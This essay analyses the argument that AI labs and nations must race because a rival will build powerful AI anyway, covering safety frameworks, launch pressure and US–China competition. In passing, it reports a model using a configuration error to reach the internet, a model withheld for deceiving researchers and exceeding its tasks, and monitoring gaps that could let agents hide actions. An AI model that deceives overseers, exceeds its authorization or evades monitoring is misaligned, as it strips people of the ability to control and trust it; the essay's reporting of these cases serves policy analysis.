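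OpenAI's founders also wanted to be a counterweight to Google. Brockman wrote in 2016 that if many AI systems had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". This reasoning doesn't require the new company to be safer than Google, only that two powerful companies are better than one. A second lab helps if the main danger is that one person or company takes control of the world, but it makes things worse if the main danger is that a hurried lab loses control of its own system. A correspondent warned Musk in January 2016 that giving AI away might increase the risk to the world for a similar reason, and Sutskever conceded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI.

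### Whether each founding quickened the race

Each of these companies added a competitor, and OpenAI's effect on DeepMind was immediate. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February, Musk was telling Brockman to offer even more, because they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". A bidding war over researchers doesn't by itself speed up research, because many of them would have done similar work at Google, but it attracts money and people and makes a company's managers aware that a competitor is chasing them.

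OpenAI set out to stop Google from being the only serious developer of AGI, but it also contributed to the rise of at least three more developers besides itself. The founders of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence learned how to build large models at OpenAI, and xAI used OpenAI's models directly. Some of these founders would probably have worked on AI at Google or started companies even without OpenAI, so it is not entirely to blame for what they did next.

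Founding the later companies probably affected the overall pace less, because the race was already under way. Anthropic showed early restraint, which counts in its favor. Safe Superintelligence also deserves credit for planning to release nothing until it reaches its goal, since that gives rivals no product to copy. But both companies still compete for researchers, chips and investors.

### What the companies did for safety

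The founders promised benefits that would offset this pressure, and some materialized. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, an influential method of training AI systems on human judgments of their behavior. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes its own answers against written principles, and invested heavily in studying how models work internally. Universities do related research, but they could not have tested it on models as large as the companies' own.

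Safety research can also speed up the race. Training on human feedback turned language models into assistants that people would pay for, and Anthropic acknowledges a long debate over whether developing the technique "really" counted as safety research. It argues that it did, because later safety methods depended on it. That is reasonable, but anyone counting the benefits of such research also has to include its commercial effects among the drawbacks.

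Anthropic's supporters also hope for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within about eight months. Dubach points out that this doesn't prove Anthropic caused the change, since all three companies faced the same pressure from regulators. For example, the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before its summit that November. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for giving the others a policy to copy, though it has since loosened its own.

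Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In 2024 it opposed parts of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, including enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the legislature weakened the bill, Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Critics say the company lobbied against the kind of rule that would have slowed everyone equally, and that a company that regrets the race should want such a rule.

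A warning may be the contribution that is hardest to replace. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if AI safety turned out to be unsolvable, its role would be to prove this and "sound the alarm", and that it should assume safety might be unsolvable until it had enough evidence otherwise. Governments might well believe a leading developer that said its own product was too dangerous to build. Anthropic's critics complain that it has never said clearly what evidence would lead it to give such a warning.

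## "A competitor will ship it": AI product launches

The founders of these companies used the argument to justify entering the race. Their managers face a smaller version of it every few months, when a new model is nearly ready and the safety staff want more time. The argument is then that if the company waits, a competitor will release something similar and take the customers.

### How the market version differs

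A company that launches a model late loses customers, revenue and perhaps some staff, but it can usually win them back with its next model, whereas a government that loses a race for a decisive weapon might never recover. The company is also generally choosing between releasing a model now and releasing it some weeks later with better safeguards, rather than between building it and not building it.

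The rival premise is usually true for AI product launches, because several companies release comparable models within months of one another. The other premises are weaker than in the military cases. Coming first by a few weeks matters little if customers can switch, which undermines the ranking premise. For the no-alternative premise to hold, a short delay must be ruled out as well as treaties and defenses. The independence premise is hard to defend because companies respond to one another's launches, sometimes within a day.

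The moral premise is the weakest one here, because much of what the company would lose by waiting would go to competitors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a six-week delay would cut the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point, which is worth $500 million on average. The company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, so its managers value the delay at $100 million. Waiting would lose the company $300 million in profit, so they launch. But most of that $300 million would go to competitors. The main cost to the public is that some customers would use a slightly worse product for six weeks, and if that comes to $50 million, the company should wait. The answer can change if those customers would switch to a more dangerous product.

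Companies face this decision at every launch, so small risks add up. A 0.5% chance of a serious accident at each launch becomes a nearly 4% chance of at least one over eight launches. But a company can also wait once, see what it loses, and decide differently next time, which Truman could not do with the hydrogen bomb.

Some commercial losses do last. A popular product pays for chips and shows its maker how people use it, and a company that falls far enough behind may run out of money.

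### ChatGPT and the replies to it

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Anthropic held Claude back from public release until 14 March 2023. Anthropic recovered from the late start and later announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). One recovery doesn't show that waiting is safe for most companies, since a start-up that waited and went bankrupt would be easy to overlook.

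The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had hurried ChatGPT out because they worried that a competitor would release a chatbot before their next model, GPT-4, was ready. At the time, two of the most likely competitors, Anthropic and Google, were holding back their own chatbots, Claude and LaMDA, from general release. Either company might have launched within months, so the worry was reasonable, but OpenAI's launch made both move sooner than they otherwise might have.

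Google announced its answer, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Both launches went badly. Google's advertising showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot produced messages threatening some users and declaring love for a New York Times columnist. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions.

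Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". He could hardly have denied that Microsoft contributed to Google's hurry. Microsoft gained little in search, where Bing's worldwide share rose by less than one percentage point during 2023, according to StatCounter. Google had more to fear from people using chatbots instead of search engines, but that danger would take years to develop, and a few more weeks of checking Bard would not have made it much worse.

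### Shorter safety tests

The evidence that competition has shortened safety testing comes mostly from anonymous employees and testers. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days for work that had once taken months, partly because of pressure to stay ahead of competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions such reports in its account of the safety framework OpenAI published that month.

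OpenAI's defense is that it now tests more efficiently. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires automated tests for every covered model. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, follow if an internal safety group wants more evidence. Automation can make a short test as good as a long one at finding the dangers its designers had in mind, but a short test is less likely to find unexpected ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work.

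### What the safety frameworks say about competitors

The leading companies publish frameworks that list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will apply. Three of these frameworks now address what happens if competitors are less careful.

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. Its April 2025 framework says that if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the public announcement, says "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI reasons that a competitor's model without such safeguards raises the risk to everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

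To use the clause, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done. It must also judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. However, OpenAI's safety group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework attaches none of these conditions to that step. A careless competitor could therefore make a launch easier to approve without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

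Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contains no such permission. In version 3.1, of April 2026, the company wrote that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", nearly the same words it had used in version 3.0 in September 2025. It had given its reason in February 2025, when it called security a "collective-action problem" (Google DeepMind, 2025), meaning that each company's precautions are much less effective if the others don't take them. This is true of theft when several companies have similar models, because a thief can steal from the least secure company. It is a weaker excuse for a company whose model is well ahead, because no other company has anything as valuable to steal. The wording also leaves open what Google DeepMind would do if other companies fell short.

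Anthropic has gone furthest in rewriting its commitments. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

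An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would have to delay, depending on its competitors. Both involve "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every close competitor is adequately safe, it will delay until it matches them. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will try to copy it but won't necessarily delay.

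| Company | Competitor's conduct | Effect | What the company must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area | That the competitor has done so, before lowering them |
| Google DeepMind | Doesn't match certain safeguards | Those safeguards do society less good; no stated change in policy | Nothing specified |
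| Anthropic | Is close behind and not clearly safe | Anthropic has no commitment to delay | That it has a clear lead or that close competitors are safe, before a delay is required |

OpenAI and Anthropic set different burdens of proof. OpenAI's competitor clause requires it to keep its safeguards while it is unsure about a competitor, whereas Anthropic has to delay only when it is fairly sure about its competitors. Anthropic therefore assumes, in effect, that a rival will go ahead unless there is good evidence otherwise, which is a serious weakness in a fast-moving industry where companies hide their progress. Its promise is also weakest in a close race with a careless competitor, where Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the fewest precautions.

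### The case for the new Anthropic policy and the case against

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had shifted their focus from safety rules to competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need may be impossible for one company to implement alone. For example, the research organization RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require government help.

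The third reason is the strongest, since promising to do something impossible amounts to promising to stop. But Anthropic also says it had met its existing standard against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost, and it concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless competitors carry on, "has not yet arisen". It gave up a commitment because of a forecast about its competitors, though it thought the forecast likely enough to prepare for.

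GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but describes its own first reaction to the new policy as "rather negative". A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post, argued that the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one was "massive", and that Anthropic could have said so if it had always meant its promise to depend on other companies. Any company that drops a promise when it becomes hard to keep gives its competitors less reason to believe the next one, and restraint in a stag hunt depends on that trust.

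Anthropic has since softened the text. In April, the company explained that it had always remained free to pause in circumstances the policy did not cover (Anthropic, 2026). By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, though nobody could enforce that intention.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi notes that other companies do some of the things he criticizes OpenAI for, but adds that "reality does not grade on a curve".

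His remark points to a flaw in reasoning about marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what already exists. The reasoning works fairly well for misuse, since one more barrier on a company's model may stop nobody if terrorists can already get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. It works badly for loss of control, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make the company's own system safer. Suppose five companies each run an independent 1% risk of losing control of a system. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If one company lets its risk rise to 3%, the total rises by only about two percentage points, which its managers might consider small. If all five do, the total rises to 14.1%.

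OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor prevents it from becoming the least careful company. But if several companies follow the same rule, they can all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

Anthropic has some safeguards against this reasoning. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a report that compares it with its competitors, explains the benefits of continuing and describes what it has done to get governments to act. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must also approve the report. The company has promised to admit when its models are dangerous in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. These rules don't prevent a launch, but they let outsiders see and check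 the "someone else" argument.

### What happened when companies waited in 2026

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for less than two weeks and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

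At the end of September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had also delayed a model that year, and that Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns.

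Competitors did not wait for OpenAI, and by mid-November Anthropic's range included Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 had been due. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of professional tasks, at a twentieth of the cost. Companies choose which results to advertise, but there is no sign that the delay left OpenAI far behind.

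The financial cost of the delay is harder to estimate. OpenAI is private and does not publish regular accounts, so outsiders can't see how many customers left. Investors were still willing to value it at $1.25 trillion, though Reuters had reported in late September that it was seeking about $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg says it had also put off its stock market listing until the following year. The delay may have contributed to the valuation falling short or the listing being postponed, but so may the security incidents or market conditions.

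This was also an easy time for OpenAI to wait, because its customers already had something new to use. Gangwar notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra early in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. An assistant that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons to hold this one back. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted.

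OpenAI also ended the pause before outsiders were satisfied. It had been training again for three weeks when, on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in its internal systems. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. In November it released its first public model with a "High" rating for the ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity, and it expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

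These cases are good evidence against the claim that any delay is ruinous, and so against the no-alternative premise when the alternative is a wait of several weeks. They are weak evidence about a delay of six months, or about a smaller company with one product. Even for short delays, three cases are a small sample, and two of them involved the same company in the same month. If each delay had an even chance of doing serious harm to a company, all three would still be harmless one time in eight. Better evidence may come from Anthropic, which was days away from its own stock market debut when GPT-6.2 appeared. Listed American companies have to report revenue every quarter, so investors and critics will be able to see more of what Anthropic's next delay costs.

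## The United States and China: whether it is better to be first

AI companies could recover from most of the losses they fear from waiting. Supporters of a race with China say that a country could not recover, because whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else for good. If they are right, the United States should accept considerable danger to build it first.

### The case for racing

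In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes a short version of the argument that he often hears. In this version, America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't either. This explains why someone might race reluctantly, but not why an escaped American machine would be better than an escaped Chinese one.

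Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays give a reason to want to be first. He expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Superintelligence might, for example, make a rival's nuclear deterrent useless by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running an impenetrable missile defense. Once AI systems can do AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one. An authoritarian government with that much power might never lose it. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use part of its lead to work on safety, and to set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

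In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." On 8 September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* notes that he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centers near their homes, so the argument also served a domestic purpose.

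Bessent also stated the ranking premise outright, telling a House committee that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. If China is certain to build superintelligence, p is 1, and the decision rule favors building if an American superintelligence would do less harm than a Chinese one. The argument then depends almost entirely on how different the two would be.

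### Which harms depend on who is first

Superintelligence could do harm because of what its owner wants, or because its owner can't control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways that AGI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Of these, only deliberate misuse depends heavily on who owns the technology.

| Danger | How much the owner matters | How racing could make it worse |
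|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AGI to dominate others | A great deal | Less public oversight of whoever is in charge |
| AI systems escape control | Only if one builder is more careful | Less time for safety research |
| A rival attacks to stop the leader | Somewhat; the rival must fear the leader | More reason to attack |
| Repeated disruptions bring society down | Little | Less time to adapt |
| People gradually hand power to AI systems | Little | More pressure to rely on AI |

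The case for racing is strongest when the concern is misuse. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia if the United States stayed democratic, but they doubt that it would. A system that could defeat foreign armies would also give the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it a decisive advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier. A race also favors speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say in how the system worked. Supporters of racing can answer that elections, courts and a free press would still make abuse less likely than in a one-party state. That is plausible at the start, but less so once a few people can govern without anyone else's cooperation.

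The risk of losing control of the AI further reduces the advantage of being first. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that the risk is especially high if the assumptions behind racing are right. To give one country a decisive advantage, an AI system would have to beat other countries' AI systems as well as their armies, so it would probably have to improve extremely fast. That would leave little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stopped working. If the system escaped, its makers would face the same overwhelming power they had meant to use on others.

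Who owns the technology could still matter if American companies were more careful than Chinese ones. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, said in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. This is a reasonable argument for preferring that American companies succeed. But being careful only helps if a company has time for it, and trying harder to win can reduce that time.

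### Whether anyone could win safely

The case for being first also depends on whether it brings the expected advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country may need a large lead to dominate a rival. If AI progress were divided into 30 steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Large leads are hard to keep because competitors can copy or steal models. AI companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing a model's trained parameters, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't expect that to change soon.

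The best reply is that AI systems could improve themselves so quickly that a country one step behind would soon be 15 steps behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but say that it would also make loss of control more likely, and that no country has an advantage if nobody controls the system. Their answer is only partly successful, because a frightened government might accept a 30% chance of losing control for a 70% chance of winning.

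The rival might also attack before the leader finished. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb its rival's data centers. Katzke and Futerman examine what might prevent this:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would have no reason to race.
- The United States might hide its progress, but it would be hard to conceal the data centers, electricity and staff that the project needed.
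- China might not attack because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Espionage further complicates the case for being first. If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

This argument is clever, but it assumes governments are better informed than they usually are. China might take superintelligence seriously enough to build AI quickly, but not seriously enough to risk a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious in their 2026 paper on the triple risk of a race. They argue that superintelligence is still theoretical, that officials may dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving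 itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries could already end up fighting.

The three risks in the paper's title are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of AI. The first is easy to overlook. A government that starts a race because it can't bear to lose may make its rival try harder and still lose. The paper shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support.

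### What the critics' payoff tables show

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma, which is how they think supporters of racing see the situation, and revise the payoffs in three steps. Katzke and Futerman give only their final payoffs. They describe a stag hunt, but their numbers match one only if the second player's payoff is printed first, so the table is based on that reading. A country does better by racing if the chance that its rival races is above the figure in the last column.

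| Version | Both hold back | We race alone | We hold back alone | Both race | Racing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Always pays |
| With the dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Always pays |
| With doubts about a decisive advantage added | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
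| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |

Making a mutual race more dangerous doesn't change the best choice, because racing still beats being the only one to hold back. Doubts about a decisive advantage don't change it much either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but it is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival races. Only the last step, which raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, produces a stag hunt.

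They could have made a stronger case from their own premises. They count the dangers of racing only when both countries race, although a country that raced alone could also lose control. If that risk lowered the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2 in the third version, holding back would be better whenever p was below 0.5, even without the extra benefits of cooperation.

The thresholds of 0.67 and 0.89 are not estimates, because they depend on the exact numbers in the tables, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on anything but the order of those numbers. In every version of the tables, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, so the disagreement is about what to do when the rival might not race.

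Bessent describes that situation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do in it. They consider it unrealistic because no country is certain to race whatever others do. Supporters of racing can fairly reply that a government must still decide what to do if its rival is *almost* certain to race. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a possible answer, that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, and if a second racer adds enough danger, two countries racing could be worse for America than China racing alone.

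Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider whether a country could deter its rival from racing. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each side would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, with cyberattacks first and missiles as a last resort. This might buy time, but better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence without huge data centers, and a mistaken attack could start a war. They are unsure whether to recommend the proposal. With deterrence in doubt, the no-alternative premise depends largely on whether the two countries can reach an agreement.

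### When governments and citizens rank outcomes differently

A government may consider its own defeat as bad as human extinction, since the state loses everything either way, but its citizens may disagree. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build a superintelligence that either escapes control or gives China a decisive advantage. A government that considers a decisive Chinese advantage as bad as losing control would build, because the 10% risk is smaller than the 20% risk.

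The same figures look different to someone who cares mainly about extinction. Suppose losing control would mean extinction, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States holds back, the chance of extinction is 10% of 20%, or 2%. Building raises it to 10%. By this measure, building would be safer only if China were more than 50% likely to lose control of its system.

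Most people would be somewhere in between. Let c be how bad Chinese dominance would be, on a scale where extinction is 1. The expected harm is 0.1 from building and 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × c) from holding back, so building is better only if c is above about 0.44. If China were less careful and had a 30% chance of losing control, that threshold would fall to about 0.29. For someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be a third as bad as extinction, the better choice therefore depends on how careful Chinese engineers are.

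The government in this example would keep building until its own estimate of the risk of losing control reached 20%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might similarly "tolerate a double-digit risk" of losing control. The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which suggests that some citizens share the government's ranking. Arthur Compton, who urged the Americans to hurry in a 1942 memo, disagreed with that ranking. He said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity with an atomic test that destroyed the atmosphere.

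Katzke and Futerman think governments can cooperate without being so selfless. If a race is dangerous enough to the countries in it, both will prefer joint restraint out of self-interest. But that preference will only lead to restraint if each thinks the other will hold back, so a lot depends on what China intends.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

China almost certainly wants to catch up with the United States in AI. Mint reports that in September 2026 a senior Chinese official called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the two countries' rivalry. President Xi Jinping has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and is pushing for an industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Officials have defended China's pace despite American calls to slow down. Mint's *AI race*, an opinion column,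 says Beijing has dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and suspects the calls are meant to hold China back.

This makes Bessent's claim that China won't pause believable, at least if he means that China won't pause alone while it is behind. But wanting to catch up is different from racing to build a superintelligence that could dominate the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, found in 2025 that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence on spending and the concentration of resources showed China pursuing an AGI race. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that limited resources and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress.

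Some of this evidence is dated. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026, heads of Chinese labs were talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they might build the technology that Americans fear without sharing the American reason for wanting it first. This is one observer's impression, and companies have commercial reasons to sound ambitious.

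Chinese officials are also paying more attention to loss of control. In July, Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control", and in September a government safety framework warned of AI's "self-accelerating trend". On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing down, and it may express only the journal's view. A government that understands the danger could become more willing to hold back, or more determined to keep a rival from building powerful AI first.

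Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks" that American companies were debating. Mint found engineers at leading Chinese labs who considered existential danger a distant concern because they were still months or more behind. What they say now may therefore be a poor guide to how they would behave if they were ahead.

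Chinese models are close enough to American ones to make the fear of a rival reasonable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but fell to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile". Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans exaggerate the threat by mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Evaluations over the previous year had consistently put Chinese models months behind, while commentators kept saying China was catching up.

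Access to chips limits how fast China can develop AI, and Bessent told the House committee that it was "very important" to prevent other countries from getting advanced ones. But Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, such as by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues infer that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either. A government that believed there would be "no day after tomorrow" would probably not let companies sell its rival chips that could help it win.

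Bessent's claim that China won't pause is also in tension with his complaint that Chinese companies copy American models. On 8 September, American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of extracting billions of tokens from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. If Chinese progress depends heavily on this copying, an American pause would slow China too, because its companies would have nothing newer to copy. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it depends on copying only a little, in which case China could keep going, but the accusation would matter less.

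American ambitions may also strengthen Chinese ones. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China is committed to AI leadership because it "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He doesn't speak for the government, and China would want advanced AI even without an American threat. But his reasoning closely resembles Bessent's, and an American program meant to achieve lasting superiority would give it more support in Beijing. Dario Amodei, for example, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

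The evidence suggests that China will very probably keep developing powerful AI, but that it is much less likely to be racing to superintelligence already. If ordinary progress leads to superintelligence anyway, China's continued development is enough to support the premise that a rival will build it. If superintelligence instead takes a deliberate and enormous effort, as the atomic bomb did, the premise depends on China already being in that race, and the case for an American Manhattan Project is considerably weaker.

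### What a lead could be used for

Even a justified race is only worth winning if the winner can do something useful with its lead. Suppose the United States is four months ahead, about the average lag of the best open-weight models in early 2026. If it stops while China continues at full speed, China catches up in four months. If it works at half speed instead, the lead lasts eight months, but American progress is still delayed by only four months. If China slows by a quarter because it has no new American models to learn from, the United States could stop completely for a little over five months before China caught up.

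Four months would allow for much better testing, but nobody knows whether it would be enough to learn how to control a superintelligence. Aschenbrenner plans to use the time once AI systems can do much of the safety research themselves, when a month of research might achieve far more than it does now. But people would have to trust those systems' work before they knew how to control them.

A country also can't use the same months of its lead both to dominate its rival and to work on safety. Suppose it needs to be six months ahead to dominate. If it is seven months ahead, it can use only one month for safety without losing the advantage it raced for. If it is four months ahead, it has no decisive advantage to lose and could use all four months for safety. A country that wants both domination and safety therefore needs a much longer lead than one that wants only time to be careful.

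Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. Qian asked people in Washington a similar question, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Several said they would be more comfortable slowing down if the lead were longer. Unless someone specifies how long a lead is enough, any lead can seem too short, and a country that plans to get ahead first and slow down later may never slow down.

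Amodei has come closer than most to proposing a use for the lead. In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and should keep that lead as large as possible to give themselves "breathing room". His general principle leaves open how much of the lead to keep in reserve. Anthropic has promised to delay a dangerous model only while the company itself has a clear lead, and the promise doesn't bind other American companies.

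The American government appears to have made no comparable promise. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He and Xi have since agreed to pursue some joint guardrails. The lead Aschenbrenner describes could allow such a government to slow down, but it would not give the government a reason to do so.

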